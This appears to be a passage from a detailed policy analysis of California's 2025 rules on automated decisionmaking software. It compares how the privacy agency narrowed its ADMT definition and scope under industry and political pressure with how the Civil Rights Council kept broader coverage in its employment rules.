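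"A key factor" is still a looser standard than the near-automatic refusals in the SCHUFA case, because a score could meet it even if reviewers departed from the score fairly often. The ruling also came three years after Californians voted, so a judge asking what voters understood by "automated decisionmaking" in 2020 could reasonably give it little weight. But the ruling does rule out the claim that European law had a settled meaning under which any human role takes a decision out of scope.

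The SCHUFA ruling also complicates the agency's claim that its final definition is consistent with the EU's approach. Suppose a company sells scores to employers whose recruiters read each file and have full authority, but still reject nearly everyone with a low score. California's test depends on the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority, so these employers would not be using ADMT. The European court looked at how far the outcome followed the score, so under its reasoning the score itself might be the decision, whatever the recruiters did afterwards. Some comments on the May text asked the agency both to restore its 2023 definition and to align it with the GDPR. That request would be contradictory if Article 22 excluded all advisory software, but after SCHUFA it seems optimistic rather than contradictory.

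### The agency's reasons

The California agency, the CPPA, explained its change more fully than New York's regulator had. It wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it modified the definition in response to comments recommending a narrower one, closer to how other jurisdictions treat ADMT.

The agency did not say whose comments it was responding to. CalChamber's phrase "without human involvement" appears in the final definition, but the phrase is common, and other commenters used close variants. The agency also gave it a stricter meaning. CalChamber's argument implied that it was enough for a person to be able to overturn a result, but the agency requires a person to have examined it.

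Pressure also came from outside the comment process. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped to draft the ballot measure, criticised the ADMT provisions at a meeting on November 8, 2024, two weeks before the formal comment period opened. CalChamber's letter cites his remarks to support its complaint that the scope was confusing and extremely broad. The Governor also wrote to the agency before it revised the text. The board was already divided, and it might have narrowed the definition even if it had received fewer letters from businesses.

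Some of the agency's stated reasons are stronger than others. One was to simplify implementation "at this time" by reducing the types of technology in scope. Any narrowing would do that, including one that exempted nearly everything. Consistency with other jurisdictions is a better reason because it would matter even if no company had asked for the change, though the match with EU rules is only partial.

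The agency's third reason was that use without human involvement is "a higher-risk use". This is plausible, since a reviewer who examines the file might catch a mistake. But six months earlier, the agency had judged it necessary to cover software that substantially facilitates human decisions, because heavy reliance on it can cause harm. The agency did not later say that this judgment was wrong or offer new evidence about reviewed decisions. It narrowed the definition to cover what it considered the greater part of the risk it had identified, and said it might revisit the definition in a future rulemaking.

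The CPPA did not concede the legal argument either. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its response to comments on the May text, it maintained that the statute is not limited to "solely" automated decisions and that both the November definition and the revised one were within its powers. Officially, then, the narrowing was a policy choice. But CalChamber had warned that the rules were open to challenge, and an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason not to admit doubts about its authority. The risk of losing in court may therefore have mattered more than the written responses suggest.

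### What the agency refused in the last round

Consumer Reports (2025) called the May text's "overall contraction in scope" disappointing and repeated that the broader rules had been well within the agency's authority, while many businesses thought the definition was still too wide. The commenters' requests are clear enough, but the agency's answers identify comments only by number, and each number refers to a point rather than an organisation. For example, comments 103 and 104 match two consecutive points in the Business Software Alliance's letter. Counting the numbers would therefore give little indication of how many organisations were on each side.

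| Request on the May 2025 text | Would make the definition | Agency's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only fully automated systems | Narrower | Refused: the statute is not limited to "solely" automated decisions |
| Cover only final decisions that use machine learning and have legal or significant effects | Narrower | Refused: the definition already focuses on a higher-risk use |
| Require review of "necessary" rather than "relevant" information | Narrower | Refused, though reviewers need not analyse "all" information |
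| Exempt software that recruiters use to search by keyword | Narrower | Refused: the rules should apply if it makes a significant decision without human involvement |
| Limit profiling to profiling that replaces human decision-making | Narrower | Granted in the text, although the agency said it disagreed |
| Cover software that assists a decision, or on which people rely heavily | Broader | Refused: the rules focus on use without human involvement |
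| Require that reviewers have enough time and resources | Broader | Refused: the duty to analyse the output already includes this |
| Restore the reference to AI | Broader | Refused: the definition covers AI without naming it |

Some of the business requests would have left the human-involvement test with little effect. One proposal would have let a company adopt a protocol on what information a decision needs and have knowledgeable staff analyse outputs "when appropriate" instead of reviewing each result. An employer could then reject 1,000 applicants by software, have a trained recruiter examine 20 of the files, and claim human involvement in all 1,000 decisions. Another comment argued that a decision based solely on a calculator, "while perhaps not advisable", should be exempt. The agency refused both requests, along with one to exclude agentic AI systems that automate routine business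 functions. It answered that such systems are covered if a business uses them as ADMT to make a significant decision.

The agency made one concession, on profiling. Commenters feared that the statement that ADMT "includes profiling" might cover software that tracks workers' behaviour without deciding anything about them. The agency replied that the text was already clear, but added words limiting the reference to profiling that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It classed the edit as non-substantial, which was correct on its own reading of its May text. But the statute mentions profiling without any such limit, which is the best textual argument for covering software that only informs a human. The added words rule out that argument for as long as the regulation stands.

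Other commenters warned that the new definition would repeat New York's experience, with employers pointing to minimal human involvement to stay outside the law. The agency answered that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because a business that used ADMT and ignored the rules would be breaking the law. This does not meet the objection, since employers in New York were not free to break the law either. A California business that decides its reviewers are sufficiently involved will send applicants no ADMT notice, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it is exempt or breaking the law, as they did in New York.

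The more fundamental objection was that even conscientious reviewers may defer to the software. Several comments cited automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output when other information should prompt doubt, and said research had documented it well. The final definition is much easier to defend if the typical reviewer resists this tendency. Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 100 suitable applicants, and a recruiter who meets all three conditions reviews every file. If the recruiter reverses 80 of the rejections, the review has achieved most of what the rule could, and leaving the tool out of scope does applicants little harm. If the recruiter reverses five, 95 people lose an interview because of the software, with no notice and no right to an explanation under the ADMT rules. The final definition excludes the tool in both cases, whereas the November text would have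 covered it in both, as long as its score was a key factor in the decisions.

The agency did not estimate how often reviewers catch such errors. It pointed to existing laws against discrimination and to the second of its three conditions. Commenters had asked it to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time", and a thorough description from the developer of how the software reaches its results. The agency replied that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". This reading is stricter than the one many businesses will have taken from the definition, and it could matter once enforcement starts. An employer that allows its recruiters ten seconds per file would have trouble showing that they analysed anything, and its software would then be ADMT. But the agency put this reading in an appendix rather than in the regulation, and it set no minimum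 time.

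## California's privacy rules: the uses taken out of scope, the cost estimates and the political pressure

The human-involvement test determined which software counted as ADMT. The CPPA also cut the list of uses of that software that would trigger duties. Its November 2024 proposal covered significant decisions, behavioural advertising, several kinds of profiling and the training of AI models. The rules the board adopted in July 2025 require a notice, an opt-out and an explanation only for significant decisions.

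### The uses that left the rules

The table follows the changes that the CPPA listed in its final statement of reasons.

| Use | November 2024 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural advertising | Risk assessment, notice and opt-out | No duty specific to advertising |
| Profiling people in publicly accessible places | Risk assessment, notice and opt-out | Risk assessment only, for inferences from someone's presence in a "sensitive location" |
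| Profiling workers, job applicants and students | Risk assessment, notice and opt-out | Risk assessment only, for inferences from systematic observation |
| Training AI or ADMT on personal information | Risk assessment, notice and opt-out | Risk assessment only, if the business intends certain high-risk uses |

In the last three rows, the company still has a duty, but the individual no longer has any part in it. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* points out that companies will not have to publish their risk assessments and that regulators will see the full reports only if they ask. Suppose a shopping centre tracks visitors with sensors and infers what they can afford. Under the proposal, it would have had to assess the risks, tell visitors and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The final provision applies only if the visitor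 is somewhere like a clinic or a food pantry, and it requires only a risk assessment.

Behavioural advertising, which targets people using a profile of their activity, caused the sharpest legal dispute. The proposed definition included advertisements that a business shows its own customers using data it collected itself. Board member Alastair Mactaggart and many commenters objected in November 2024, according to Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024). Mactaggart said he and the other drafters of the ballot measure had deliberately left such "first-party" advertising alone. The measure lets consumers stop a business from selling or sharing their data, but not from using the data to advertise to them.

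This is a good argument, because the voters approved a specific rule on advertising data and only a brief instruction on ADMT. The agency could have replied that the statute counts predictions about a person's interests as profiling, and that targeted advertising works by predicting interests. It instead said it removed advertising to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time" by reducing the number of risk assessments, and did not rely on either reading of the law. It could have exempted only first-party advertising and kept other advertising in scope. Companies with large stores of their own customer data probably gained most, since consumers can still opt out of the sale and sharing of data that other advertisers depend on.

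The agency gave a better reason for narrowing the rule on public places, saying that automated inferences pose significant privacy risks in a limited set of locations, such as healthcare facilities and places of worship, where people may not expect anyone to track them. This explains the shorter list of places but not why people in those places lost the notice and opt-out. IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules* reports that Julian Cañete, president of the California Hispanic Chamber of Commerce, had asked for changes to the public profiling provisions at the board's April 2025 meeting. At the same meeting, Swati Chintala of TechEquity, an advocacy group, urged the board to balance the industry's "immense power" with privacy protection.

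The proposal's training provisions had also referred to deepfakes and the operation of generative models. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that deepfakes were outside the scope of a privacy rulemaking and should be left to the legislature, which had passed several laws on them in 2024. The agency removed both references and adopted a test of intent that commenters had requested. If a company trains a general image model on customers' photographs and a client later turns it into a facial-recognition system, the company needs an assessment only if it intended that use. The rules specify what counts as evidence of intent, which makes it harder for a company to deny it.

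Once those passages were gone, the agency also deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence", explaining that the rules no longer used the term and could still apply to personal information that AI processes. The deletion by itself therefore exempts nothing, but it removed one basis for an objection by 18 state legislators, who had complained that the ballot measure does not mention AI and that the legislature had never given the agency authority over it. They were only partly right, because an amendment that took effect in January 2025 had extended the statute's definition of personal information to include AI systems capable of outputting it. The agency therefore clearly had some authority involving AI, though not a general power to regulate it.

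### Fewer covered decisions

The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods and services" from the list of significant decisions. Removing criminal justice probably matters little, because the privacy statute regulates businesses and not courts or police. Removing essential goods matters more. Consumer Watchdog gives the example of an algorithm that uses location, order history and income to choose which customers get their groceries first, including during a natural disaster.

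A smaller edit affects the app-based drivers whose organisations had asked for broader rules. Decisions about "allocation or assignment of work" now count only for employees, so the rules no longer cover software that assigns rides to drivers who are independent contractors. The agency also stated that a landlord's software makes no significant decision if it checks only whether a flat is vacant and the payment has gone through. That exclusion removes almost no protection for tenants, since the software doesn't evaluate them.

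For most of these cuts, as for advertising, the agency said it wanted to simplify implementation "at this time". It added that the revised list was consistent with the GDPR and the Colorado Privacy Act. The comparison with Colorado doesn't justify the main deletions, because that state's own list of important decisions includes insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services.

A few edits tightened the rules. The agency dropped an exception that would have let businesses refuse an opt-out for security or fraud prevention, though it had intended that exception only for kinds of profiling it was now removing from the rules. At commenters' suggestion, it also required businesses to explain how they will make decisions about people who opt out.

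### What compliance would cost

The agency estimated how many firms each part of the rules would cover and how many hours compliance would take. It then modelled what would happen to the state's economy if firms spent money on compliance instead of investing it. It projected a first-year loss of $50 billion in output and 98,000 jobs, but expected later benefits to far outweigh these losses.

Opponents cited the agency's projected costs but left out its projected benefits. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* cites $14 billion in business costs over ten years and 126,000 lost jobs by 2030, and attributes both figures to the agency's own study. It adds that an analysis by Capitol Matrix Consulting found "massive flaws" in the agency's estimates and that the true damage could be far worse. It omits the agency's prediction of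 233,000 new jobs by the tenth year. The two sides also used different cost totals, since the agency's final statement puts the original ten-year cost at $9.725 billion.

The same statement reports that the revisions cut this to $4.835 billion, a fall of $4.89 billion. It breaks down the new total but not the old one, so readers have to estimate how much of the fall came from narrower scope.

Risk assessments are now estimated to cost businesses $621 million over ten years, after the agency reduced the number of firms by 2% and the hours per firm by 10%. Without those reductions, the estimate would have been about $704 million. The 2% reduction came from dropping behavioural advertising, the most contested deletion in the package. It saved businesses only roughly $14 million on risk assessments, probably because most firms that target advertisements have to carry out an assessment for some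 other reason.

Agency staff expected first-year costs to fall from $834 million to $143 million and 90% of the businesses to no longer be covered, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway*, a republished CalMatters article. These figures most likely describe the ADMT rules alone, because only 10% of businesses, or 5,233 firms, will have to comply with them, according to the final statement's estimate. If ten-year costs fell in the same proportion, the ADMT rules would have cost about $2.6 billion before the changes, compared with $448 million after. Deleting provisions elsewhere saved another $52 million, and the rest of the savings must come from cybersecurity audits.

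| Part of the rules | Final ten-year cost | Estimated fall | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.44 billion | $2.59 billion | 53% |
| ADMT | $0.45 billion | $2.16 billion | 44% |
| Risk assessments | $0.62 billion | $0.08 billion | 2% |
| Other updates | $0.33 billion | $0.05 billion | 1% |

On these assumptions, narrower scope accounts for a little under half of the fall. The true share could be higher, but it is probably not above three quarters. The agency also cut the hours for each cybersecurity audit by 25%, which alone should have saved more than $1.1 billion. The share could also be lower, since some of the ADMT saving comes from shorter notices rather than from exempting firms.

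Part of the audit saving came from a changed assumption rather than a change to the rules. The agency first assumed that only some firms already used a recognised cybersecurity framework, which makes an audit about 30% quicker. It later decided that existing law already required every firm to have one, and applied the reduction to all of them. That reading of the law may be correct, but if a firm has no framework, its audit will not be any cheaper.

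The estimate that 90% of businesses would drop out of scope also has weak support. The agency based it on its own "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use ADMT and cited no survey. If 20% of businesses make significant decisions without human involvement, the cost of the ADMT rules could roughly double but would still be well below the original figure.

The agency's estimate of benefits also favoured cutting the ADMT rules. The agency put the ten-year benefits at $282 billion, all from cybercrime losses that businesses would avoid because of the audits and risk assessments. It did not put a value on an applicant learning why software rejected her, or on a tenant getting a mistake corrected. The ADMT rules therefore appeared in the totals only as a cost, so cutting them appeared to save money without losing any benefits. The benefits estimate had risen from $186 billion even though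 the agency had delayed the audits and made them less demanding. Part of the increase may come from moving the ten-year period later, when the agency expected yearly benefits to be larger, but the size of the rise is a reason not to rely on either total.

### The Governor, the legislators and the board

The 18 legislators who objected to the mention of AI also cited the cost figures. In the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (February 19, 2025), they told the board that it had moved the rules forward knowing they would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and eliminate 98,000 jobs. They wrote mainly about the ADMT and AI provisions, but if the staff's $834 million comes from the same estimate, ADMT made up only about a quarter of that first-year cost. Most of the rest was for cybersecurity audits, which the statute itself requires every year.

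On the last day of the comment period, the privacy agency received a letter on legislative letterhead. Its lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed three weeks later that CalChamber had drafted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). CalChamber would not say whether it had played a role. A coalition of business groups that represents companies such as Meta had also urged lawmakers to press the agency.

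Legislators often sign letters that others drafted, and these 18 may have agreed with every word, but the letter's origin still affects how much weight it deserves as evidence. CalChamber had filed its own comment the day before, so the agency received its objections about authority and cost twice in two days, the second time as the view of elected officials. In June, the US Chamber of Commerce cited the legislators' letter to support its own comment to the agency, and anyone reading only the docket would have counted three separate objectors.

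Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board on April 23, in a letter quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. He urged it to carry out the ballot measure "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate" and warned of substantial costs. He also said his office had relayed these concerns to agency staff "over the last year", which means the contact began in about spring 2024, months before the formal proposal. Jake Snow, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, said the letter repeated "a lot of the industry talking points".

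Over the same period, the agency lost two officials whom consumer advocates had regarded as allies. They were Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, and Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting of the ADMT rules and who left in January 2025. On April 15, a coalition of nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups wrote to the board about "recent pressure" to abandon or scale back the rules. Their letter, which EPIC (2025) published, urged the agency to use the authority voters had given it.

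The remaining members disagreed in public. At the April 4 meeting, Mactaggart listed the lawsuits he expected (transcript in California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). He said opponents would argue, among other things, that the notices and risk assessments forced companies to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the statute's brief mention of ADMT delegated too much power. "We will be tied up in litigation for years," he warned. The chair, Jennifer Urban, replied that discussing the rules this way was itself "inviting litigation", whether or not a claim had any merit. She said litigation risk was not the standard that concerned her.

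Both had a point. A small agency can lose years to a weak lawsuit, so it can legitimately consider the risk of being sued. But if an agency narrows a rule whenever somebody threatens to sue, companies can get what they want without a good case. Mactaggart's objections also varied in strength. The one about first-party advertising drew on what the ballot measure provided for, but the delegation argument, if it succeeded, would threaten almost any rule on ADMT, including the narrow one the board later adopted.

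### Did comments or politics move the text?

| Date | Event | Where |
|---|---|---|
| From about spring 2024 | Governor's office relays its concerns to staff | In private |
| November 8, 2024 | Mactaggart criticises the ADMT provisions | Board meeting |
| November 22, 2024 | Agency publishes the proposal and opens comments | Docket |
| January 2025 | Le leaves the board | Outside the docket |
| February 18–19, 2025 | CalChamber and the 18 legislators file letters; comments close | Docket, though CalChamber's authorship of the second letter was not disclosed |
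| March 24, 2025 | Staff publish options for narrowing the rules | Board papers |
| April 4, 2025 | Board tells staff to remove advertising and training, and to narrow the key definitions | Board meeting |
| April 15, 2025 | Unions and privacy groups urge the board to hold firm | Open letter |
| April 23, 2025 | Newsom writes to the board | Letter to the board |
| May 1, 2025 | Board unanimously approves the narrower text | Board meeting |
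| May 9 – June 2, 2025 | Agency takes comments on the revised text | Docket |
| July 24, 2025 | Board adopts the rules with no further substantive changes | Board meeting |

Governor Newsom's letter came too late to have caused the retreat. Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week* (2025) shows that staff had published their options, including dropping the advertising, profiling and training provisions, a month before the letter. The board had acted on most of them 19 days before Newsom wrote. LAist reports that he supported the proposed rollback, so his letter endorsed a decision the board had largely made. The letter may have discouraged members from reversing that decision on May 1.

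The definition of AI is a possible exception. Staff did not include it among the six issues they put to the board on April 4, but it was gone from the text the board approved on May 1, a week after Newsom's letter. However, the board had already decided to remove the training requirements, so little in the rules still needed the term.

The earlier private contacts are harder to rule out as an influence. Nobody has published what the Governor's office told staff during 2024 or how they responded, and the rules had already become narrower between the 2023 draft and the November 2024 proposal. The timeline shows that the April letter did not cause the main cuts, but the Governor's office may still have influenced them.

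Staff told the board on April 4 that they had based the alternatives on public comments. For the definition of ADMT, they offered a broad version that covered software that merely assists a decision, as civil society groups wanted; a version limited to significant decisions made "without human oversight", as businesses commonly asked; and a middle version modelled on the GDPR and Colorado law. The final text is closest to the middle version, so businesses got much of what they had asked for but not their preferred wording.

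The number of comments doesn't explain the outcome, because the agency would have kept the draft ADMT rules if it had counted comments as votes. It received 630 submissions, and about 430 came from a letter-writing campaign that staff believed supported the draft. Trade groups and similar organisations sent about 165, civil society groups 13, and other consumers nine. Industry sent about 88% of the comments outside the campaign, but that figure overstates its lead because one civil society comment was submitted on behalf of 56 labour, consumer and civil liberties groups. Urban told the meeting that she was not sure counting was "always the best picture".

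The agency's written reasons suggest that cost and legal risk mattered more than any new evidence about privacy. Except on sensitive locations and the intent test for training, the agency seldom argued that a deleted use was less harmful than it had thought in November. "Simplify implementation" fits equally well whether commenters had persuaded the board that the rules were too expensive or the board wanted to avoid a conflict with the Governor. It also fits a board that was short of time, because the one-year deadline for finishing the rules fell in November 2025. Comments and political pressure pushed the board in the same direction, and one organisation, CalChamber, used both, so the record is not enough to separate their effects. It does show that industry applied political pressure as well as submitting comments, and that the most important decisions came after both had begun.

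### The complaint that nobody listened

When the board adopted the rules on July 24, CalChamber (2025) accused it of having "seemingly ignored" about 400 pages of comments and of disregarding what the Governor and roughly 24 lawmakers had asked for that spring.

The complaint is wrong about the process as a whole, though it has some basis if it refers only to the second round of comments. Between the two rounds, the board removed advertising, training and public profiling from the ADMT rules, shortened the list of decisions and, by its own estimate, released 90% of businesses from them. Other industry groups acknowledged these changes at the time. A lobbyist for the California African-American Chamber of Commerce called them a "step in the right direction" in Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025), and the Entertainment Software Association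 thanked the agency for "significant improvements" before asking for more. The agency made no substantive change after June 2, when businesses were still asking for a narrower definition, but it answered the second-round comments in a 141-page appendix.

The agency had left itself room to revisit the definition of ADMT, the list of significant decisions and the uses that trigger the rules. It has since asked for views on other possible rules. *Firms Seek Guidance From Calif. Privacy Agency* (Coyer, 2026) reports that, in comments on consumers' privacy rights made public in April 2026, businesses largely asked for non-binding guidance instead of formal rules, and one commenter urged the agency to hold off while companies were spending heavily to comply with the 2025 package. That same month the agency asked for views on rules about privacy notices and data collection. Bloomberg Law's *Top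 Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules* reports that the technology trade group TechNet urged it to refrain while businesses caught up with the recent changes. If the agency accepts that argument for ADMT as well, the cuts it described as suitable "at this time" will remain in place.

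## California's employment rules: a definition that kept assistance to human decisions

On March 21, 2025, the California Civil Rights Council adopted rules on employment software that apply even when the software only helps a person decide. The Council writes regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's law against discrimination at work. Its rules call the software an "automated-decision system" and took effect on October 1, 2025. Three days after the Council adopted them, the staff of California's privacy agency published options for narrowing that agency's ADMT rules. CalChamber, the US Chamber of Commerce and CCIA commented to both agencies, and all three wanted the Council to narrow its drafts.

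### The definition, draft by draft

The California Civil Rights Council held a hearing on algorithms and bias in April 2021 and discussed an informal draft in March 2022. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI and Employment* (2022) described the draft as a work in progress. The formal text, *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024), followed in May 2024. It covered any software process that screened, rated, sorted or recommended applicants or employees, or that otherwise "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making".

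The Council adapted this wording from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019, replacing consumers with applicants and employees. The bill covered a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers", according to Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme.

California's Civil Rights Council revised the draft in response to comments in October 2024 and again in February 2025. CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* quotes the final definition, which covers a process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision-making regarding an employment benefit". The new ending, "regarding an employment benefit", narrows the definition a little. For example, software that sorts employees' requests to the IT desk affects employees,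 but it is hard to describe as deciding a benefit. But the regulations define "employment benefit" broadly, to include hiring, promotion, pay and any other favourable condition of employment.

The May draft defined artificial intelligence as a machine-learning system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The final definition widened the coverage by adding "content", so it includes a chatbot that writes a summary of each interview for the hiring manager.

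The employment rules still have almost no test for human involvement. If a recruiter reads every file, understands the score and treats it as one minor factor among ten, the employer is still using an automated-decision system. Neither New York's rule nor California's final privacy rules would cover that employer.

The May draft excluded word processors, spreadsheets and map navigation. The Council took the idea from a 2020 federal executive order that exempted AI embedded in common commercial products. Employers' groups thought the list far too short, but the draft exempted spreadsheets unconditionally, which created a loophole that the privacy rules don't have. An employer could have used a spreadsheet formula to reject applicants automatically and remained outside the definition.

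### What depends on the definition

The May draft of the employment rules made it unlawful to use "selection criteria" that discriminate, and listed automated-decision systems as one example, alongside qualification standards and employment tests. By contrast, the ADMT duties in the privacy rules apply only to tools that meet those rules' definition.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and software recommends 50 of the men and 25 of the women. Trained recruiters read all 200 files but interview exactly the 75 people the software recommended. Under the privacy rules, the recruiters' review takes the software out of scope. Under the employment law, a rejected woman can argue that the selection had an adverse impact on women, and the employer has to defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. She could make the same argument about a paper test. Removing "facilitates"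 from the definition would therefore have done little to protect this employer from a lawsuit.

A narrower definition would have reduced employers' paperwork, because they must keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. CCIA's *Consideration of First Modified Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2024) shows that the association understood this. It asked the Council to cover only systems that play "a substantial role" in a decision, "not just facilitate it". As a fallback, it proposed leaving the definition alone but limiting the storage requirement to data from systems that were a significant factor in a decision.

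The broad definition protects applicants less than it appears to. The California Civil Rights Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on October 17, 2024* (2025) record that Nidhi Sinha of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for disclosure to applicants, a right to opt out and compulsory bias audits. The final rules contain none of these. An applicant has a legal claim if the software that marked her down discriminates, but the rules don't require anyone to tell her that it was used. New York's experience with complaints suggests that many applicants with such claims will never bring them.

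### Vendors and records

Employers' groups had more success with the rules on who is liable. The Council wanted the rules to cover developers of hiring software because employers often don't know how the software works. In its initial statement of reasons, it cited a Houston school district that could not check its teachers' scores because the vendor that produced them refused to disclose its algorithm.

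The May draft covered vendors in several ways. The comparison below relies mainly on *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025), a note by lawyers who represent employers. Waddell and colleagues treat the October 2024 revision as the final text, although the Council revised it again in February, so their account is most reliable on what changed by October.

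| Provision | May 2024 draft | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of an employer | Includes any third party whose services are "related to" employment decisions | A person who acts for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer" |
| Employment agency | Firms paid to identify, screen or procure applicants | Firms paid to procure applicants |
| Aiding discrimination | Names designers, developers, advertisers and vendors | No longer names them |
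| Who keeps records | Employers, and anyone who sells or provides a system | No separate duty on sellers and providers |
| What they keep | Training data, inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs, and data used to build or customise a system for a particular employer |

The definition of "agent" mattered most, because an employer's agent counts as an employer under the Act. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court had held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for discrimination if it has at least five employees and carries out regulated activities for the employer. The Council therefore could not drop agent liability, but it had to decide how far beyond that ruling to go.

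The May draft was broad, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that it would expose payroll and benefits firms to lawsuits over hiring decisions they had no part in. Under the October text, an agent "may include, in appropriate circumstances," a third party that creates a system. CCIA, whose members build general-purpose models, replied that a developer has no control over an employer who uses such a model to rank applicants, and asked for an explicit exemption. It accepted that a company that adapts a model for hiring might reasonably be liable.

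The final definition gives general-model developers much of that protection without naming them, since a company that only supplies a model doesn't recruit or screen anybody. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf is still an agent. Goldstein and Savage (2025), in *California Civil Rights Council makes final revisions to regulations*, call the new definition an expansion, while Waddell and colleagues say the Council scaled it back. Waddell and colleagues are right when the comparison is with the May draft, which would have covered a firm that prints pay slips because that service is "related to" employment. The final definition leaves the firm out because it doesn't exercise the employer's judgment about anyone.

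Vendors may have gained less from the change on aiding discrimination, which deleted a sentence applying an existing ban on aiding and abetting to software firms. The ban remains, so a court could still find that a vendor had breached it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that the Council left it to the legislature to decide how much liability developers should face.

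The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, warned that storing applicants' data for four years would increase privacy and security risks, and preferred the privacy law's more flexible standard. This is a fair concern for applicants who were not hired, but their data may be the only proof that a system discriminated. The Council also had no power to shorten the period, because a 2021 statute had raised it from two years to four.

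### What the commenters won

In *FPF Highlights Intersection of AI, Privacy, and Civil Rights* (July 2024), the Future of Privacy Forum asked for a definition aligned with other California texts that required software to play a "substantial" part in the decision. One of these texts was the privacy agency's March 2024 draft, which still said "substantially facilitate". The table compares this and other requests with the results.

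| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require a "substantial" role in the decision | CCIA, Future of Privacy Forum | Refused |
| Cover only legal or similarly significant effects | Centre for Information Policy Leadership | Refused |
| Narrow the definition of "agent" | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Largely granted |
| Spare vendors from keeping employers' records | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Granted, except for vendors that are agents |
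| Give a "safe harbor" to firms that take reasonable steps against bias | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Refused, though testing counts as evidence |
| Let a lack of bias testing count against an employer | California Employment Lawyers Association | Granted |
| Require notices, opt-outs and bias audits | Center for AI and Digital Policy | Refused |

Employers also won a change to the rules on criminal records. An employer that wants to withdraw a job offer over a conviction must first make an individualised assessment of the applicant. Under the May draft, software alone could not make that assessment. This was the closest the Council came to requiring human review, but the revision removed it. Waddell and colleagues conclude that fully automated background checks are now legal. That may be too confident, because employers must still make an individualised assessment, and a court could decide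 that the software's output isn't one.

Some of the October changes worried advocates for workers and disabled people. Claudia Center of the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund objected to a new requirement that an adverse impact involve a "substantial disparity" between groups. Hiring software can screen out a person because of a trait linked to a rare disability, and there may be too few people with that disability to compare as a group. Ken Wang of the employment lawyers' association, which had asked for the provision on missing tests, shared that concern.

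By March 2025 both camps were fairly content. The California Civil Rights Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on March 21, 2025* (2025) show Ashley Hoffman of CalChamber and Wang each thanking the Council for using their feedback, though Hoffman said some concerns remained. The US Chamber was less satisfied. It had told the Council in October 2024 to stop work on the rules, and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber in February, still had "strong concerns" about the process. In October the Chamber also complained that the revisions had not addressed its objections. That is hard to reconcile with the changes on vendors, but the Chamber also said that thirteen days had been too short to study the revisions.

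### Why "facilitates" survived

The two agencies were interpreting different statutes. The privacy statute uses the phrase "automated decisionmaking", which allowed businesses to argue that voters had meant decisions made solely by machine. The employment law does not contain that phrase, so nobody could claim that it limited the Council to full automation. The US Chamber argued instead that the Council had no authority to expand the law's scope. Accepting that argument would have given the Council a reason to abandon the rules rather than change a verb in them.

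The membership of the two boards explains less. No Council member spoke against the draft at the October or March meetings, while Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the privacy agency's board, attacked that agency's rules. But both boards adopted their final rules unanimously. The Council was also not obviously better protected from the Governor, since it belongs to a department in his administration.

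The Council's rules drew less political attention than the privacy agency's. The Council received more than forty comment letters, according to the National Law Review, while the privacy agency received 630 submissions. Four members of the public spoke on the rules at the March meeting, where the Council got through its whole agenda in 28 minutes. The minutes of the October and March meetings mention no intervention by the Governor or legislators, though they would not necessarily record private contacts. The Council had also finished before Governor Newsom wrote to the privacy agency in April.

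But inattention is a poor explanation for why the Council kept the word "facilitates." The main business associations objected to the breadth of the definition more than once. If the Council had kept the word because nobody powerful was watching, it should have kept its provisions on vendors too, but it gave up much of those. A Council that was simply hostile to employers would also have been unlikely to make those concessions.

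Cost is a somewhat better supported explanation. The Council said in its initial statement that the rules would clarify existing law "without imposing any new burdens", so it published no large estimate that opponents could use against it. In the privacy agency's rulemaking, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) could cite a direct cost to businesses of $1.2 billion. The Council's figure of zero was an assumption, and an implausible one for the May draft, which would have made vendors store training data for years. For the employment rules, the Chamber cited a legislative analysis of a separate but similar bill, AB 2930, which estimated that the bill could cost state agencies "hundreds of millions of dollars annually". The employment rules probably cost less than the privacy rules because they require no notices, opt-outs or risk assessments, but nobody measured the difference.

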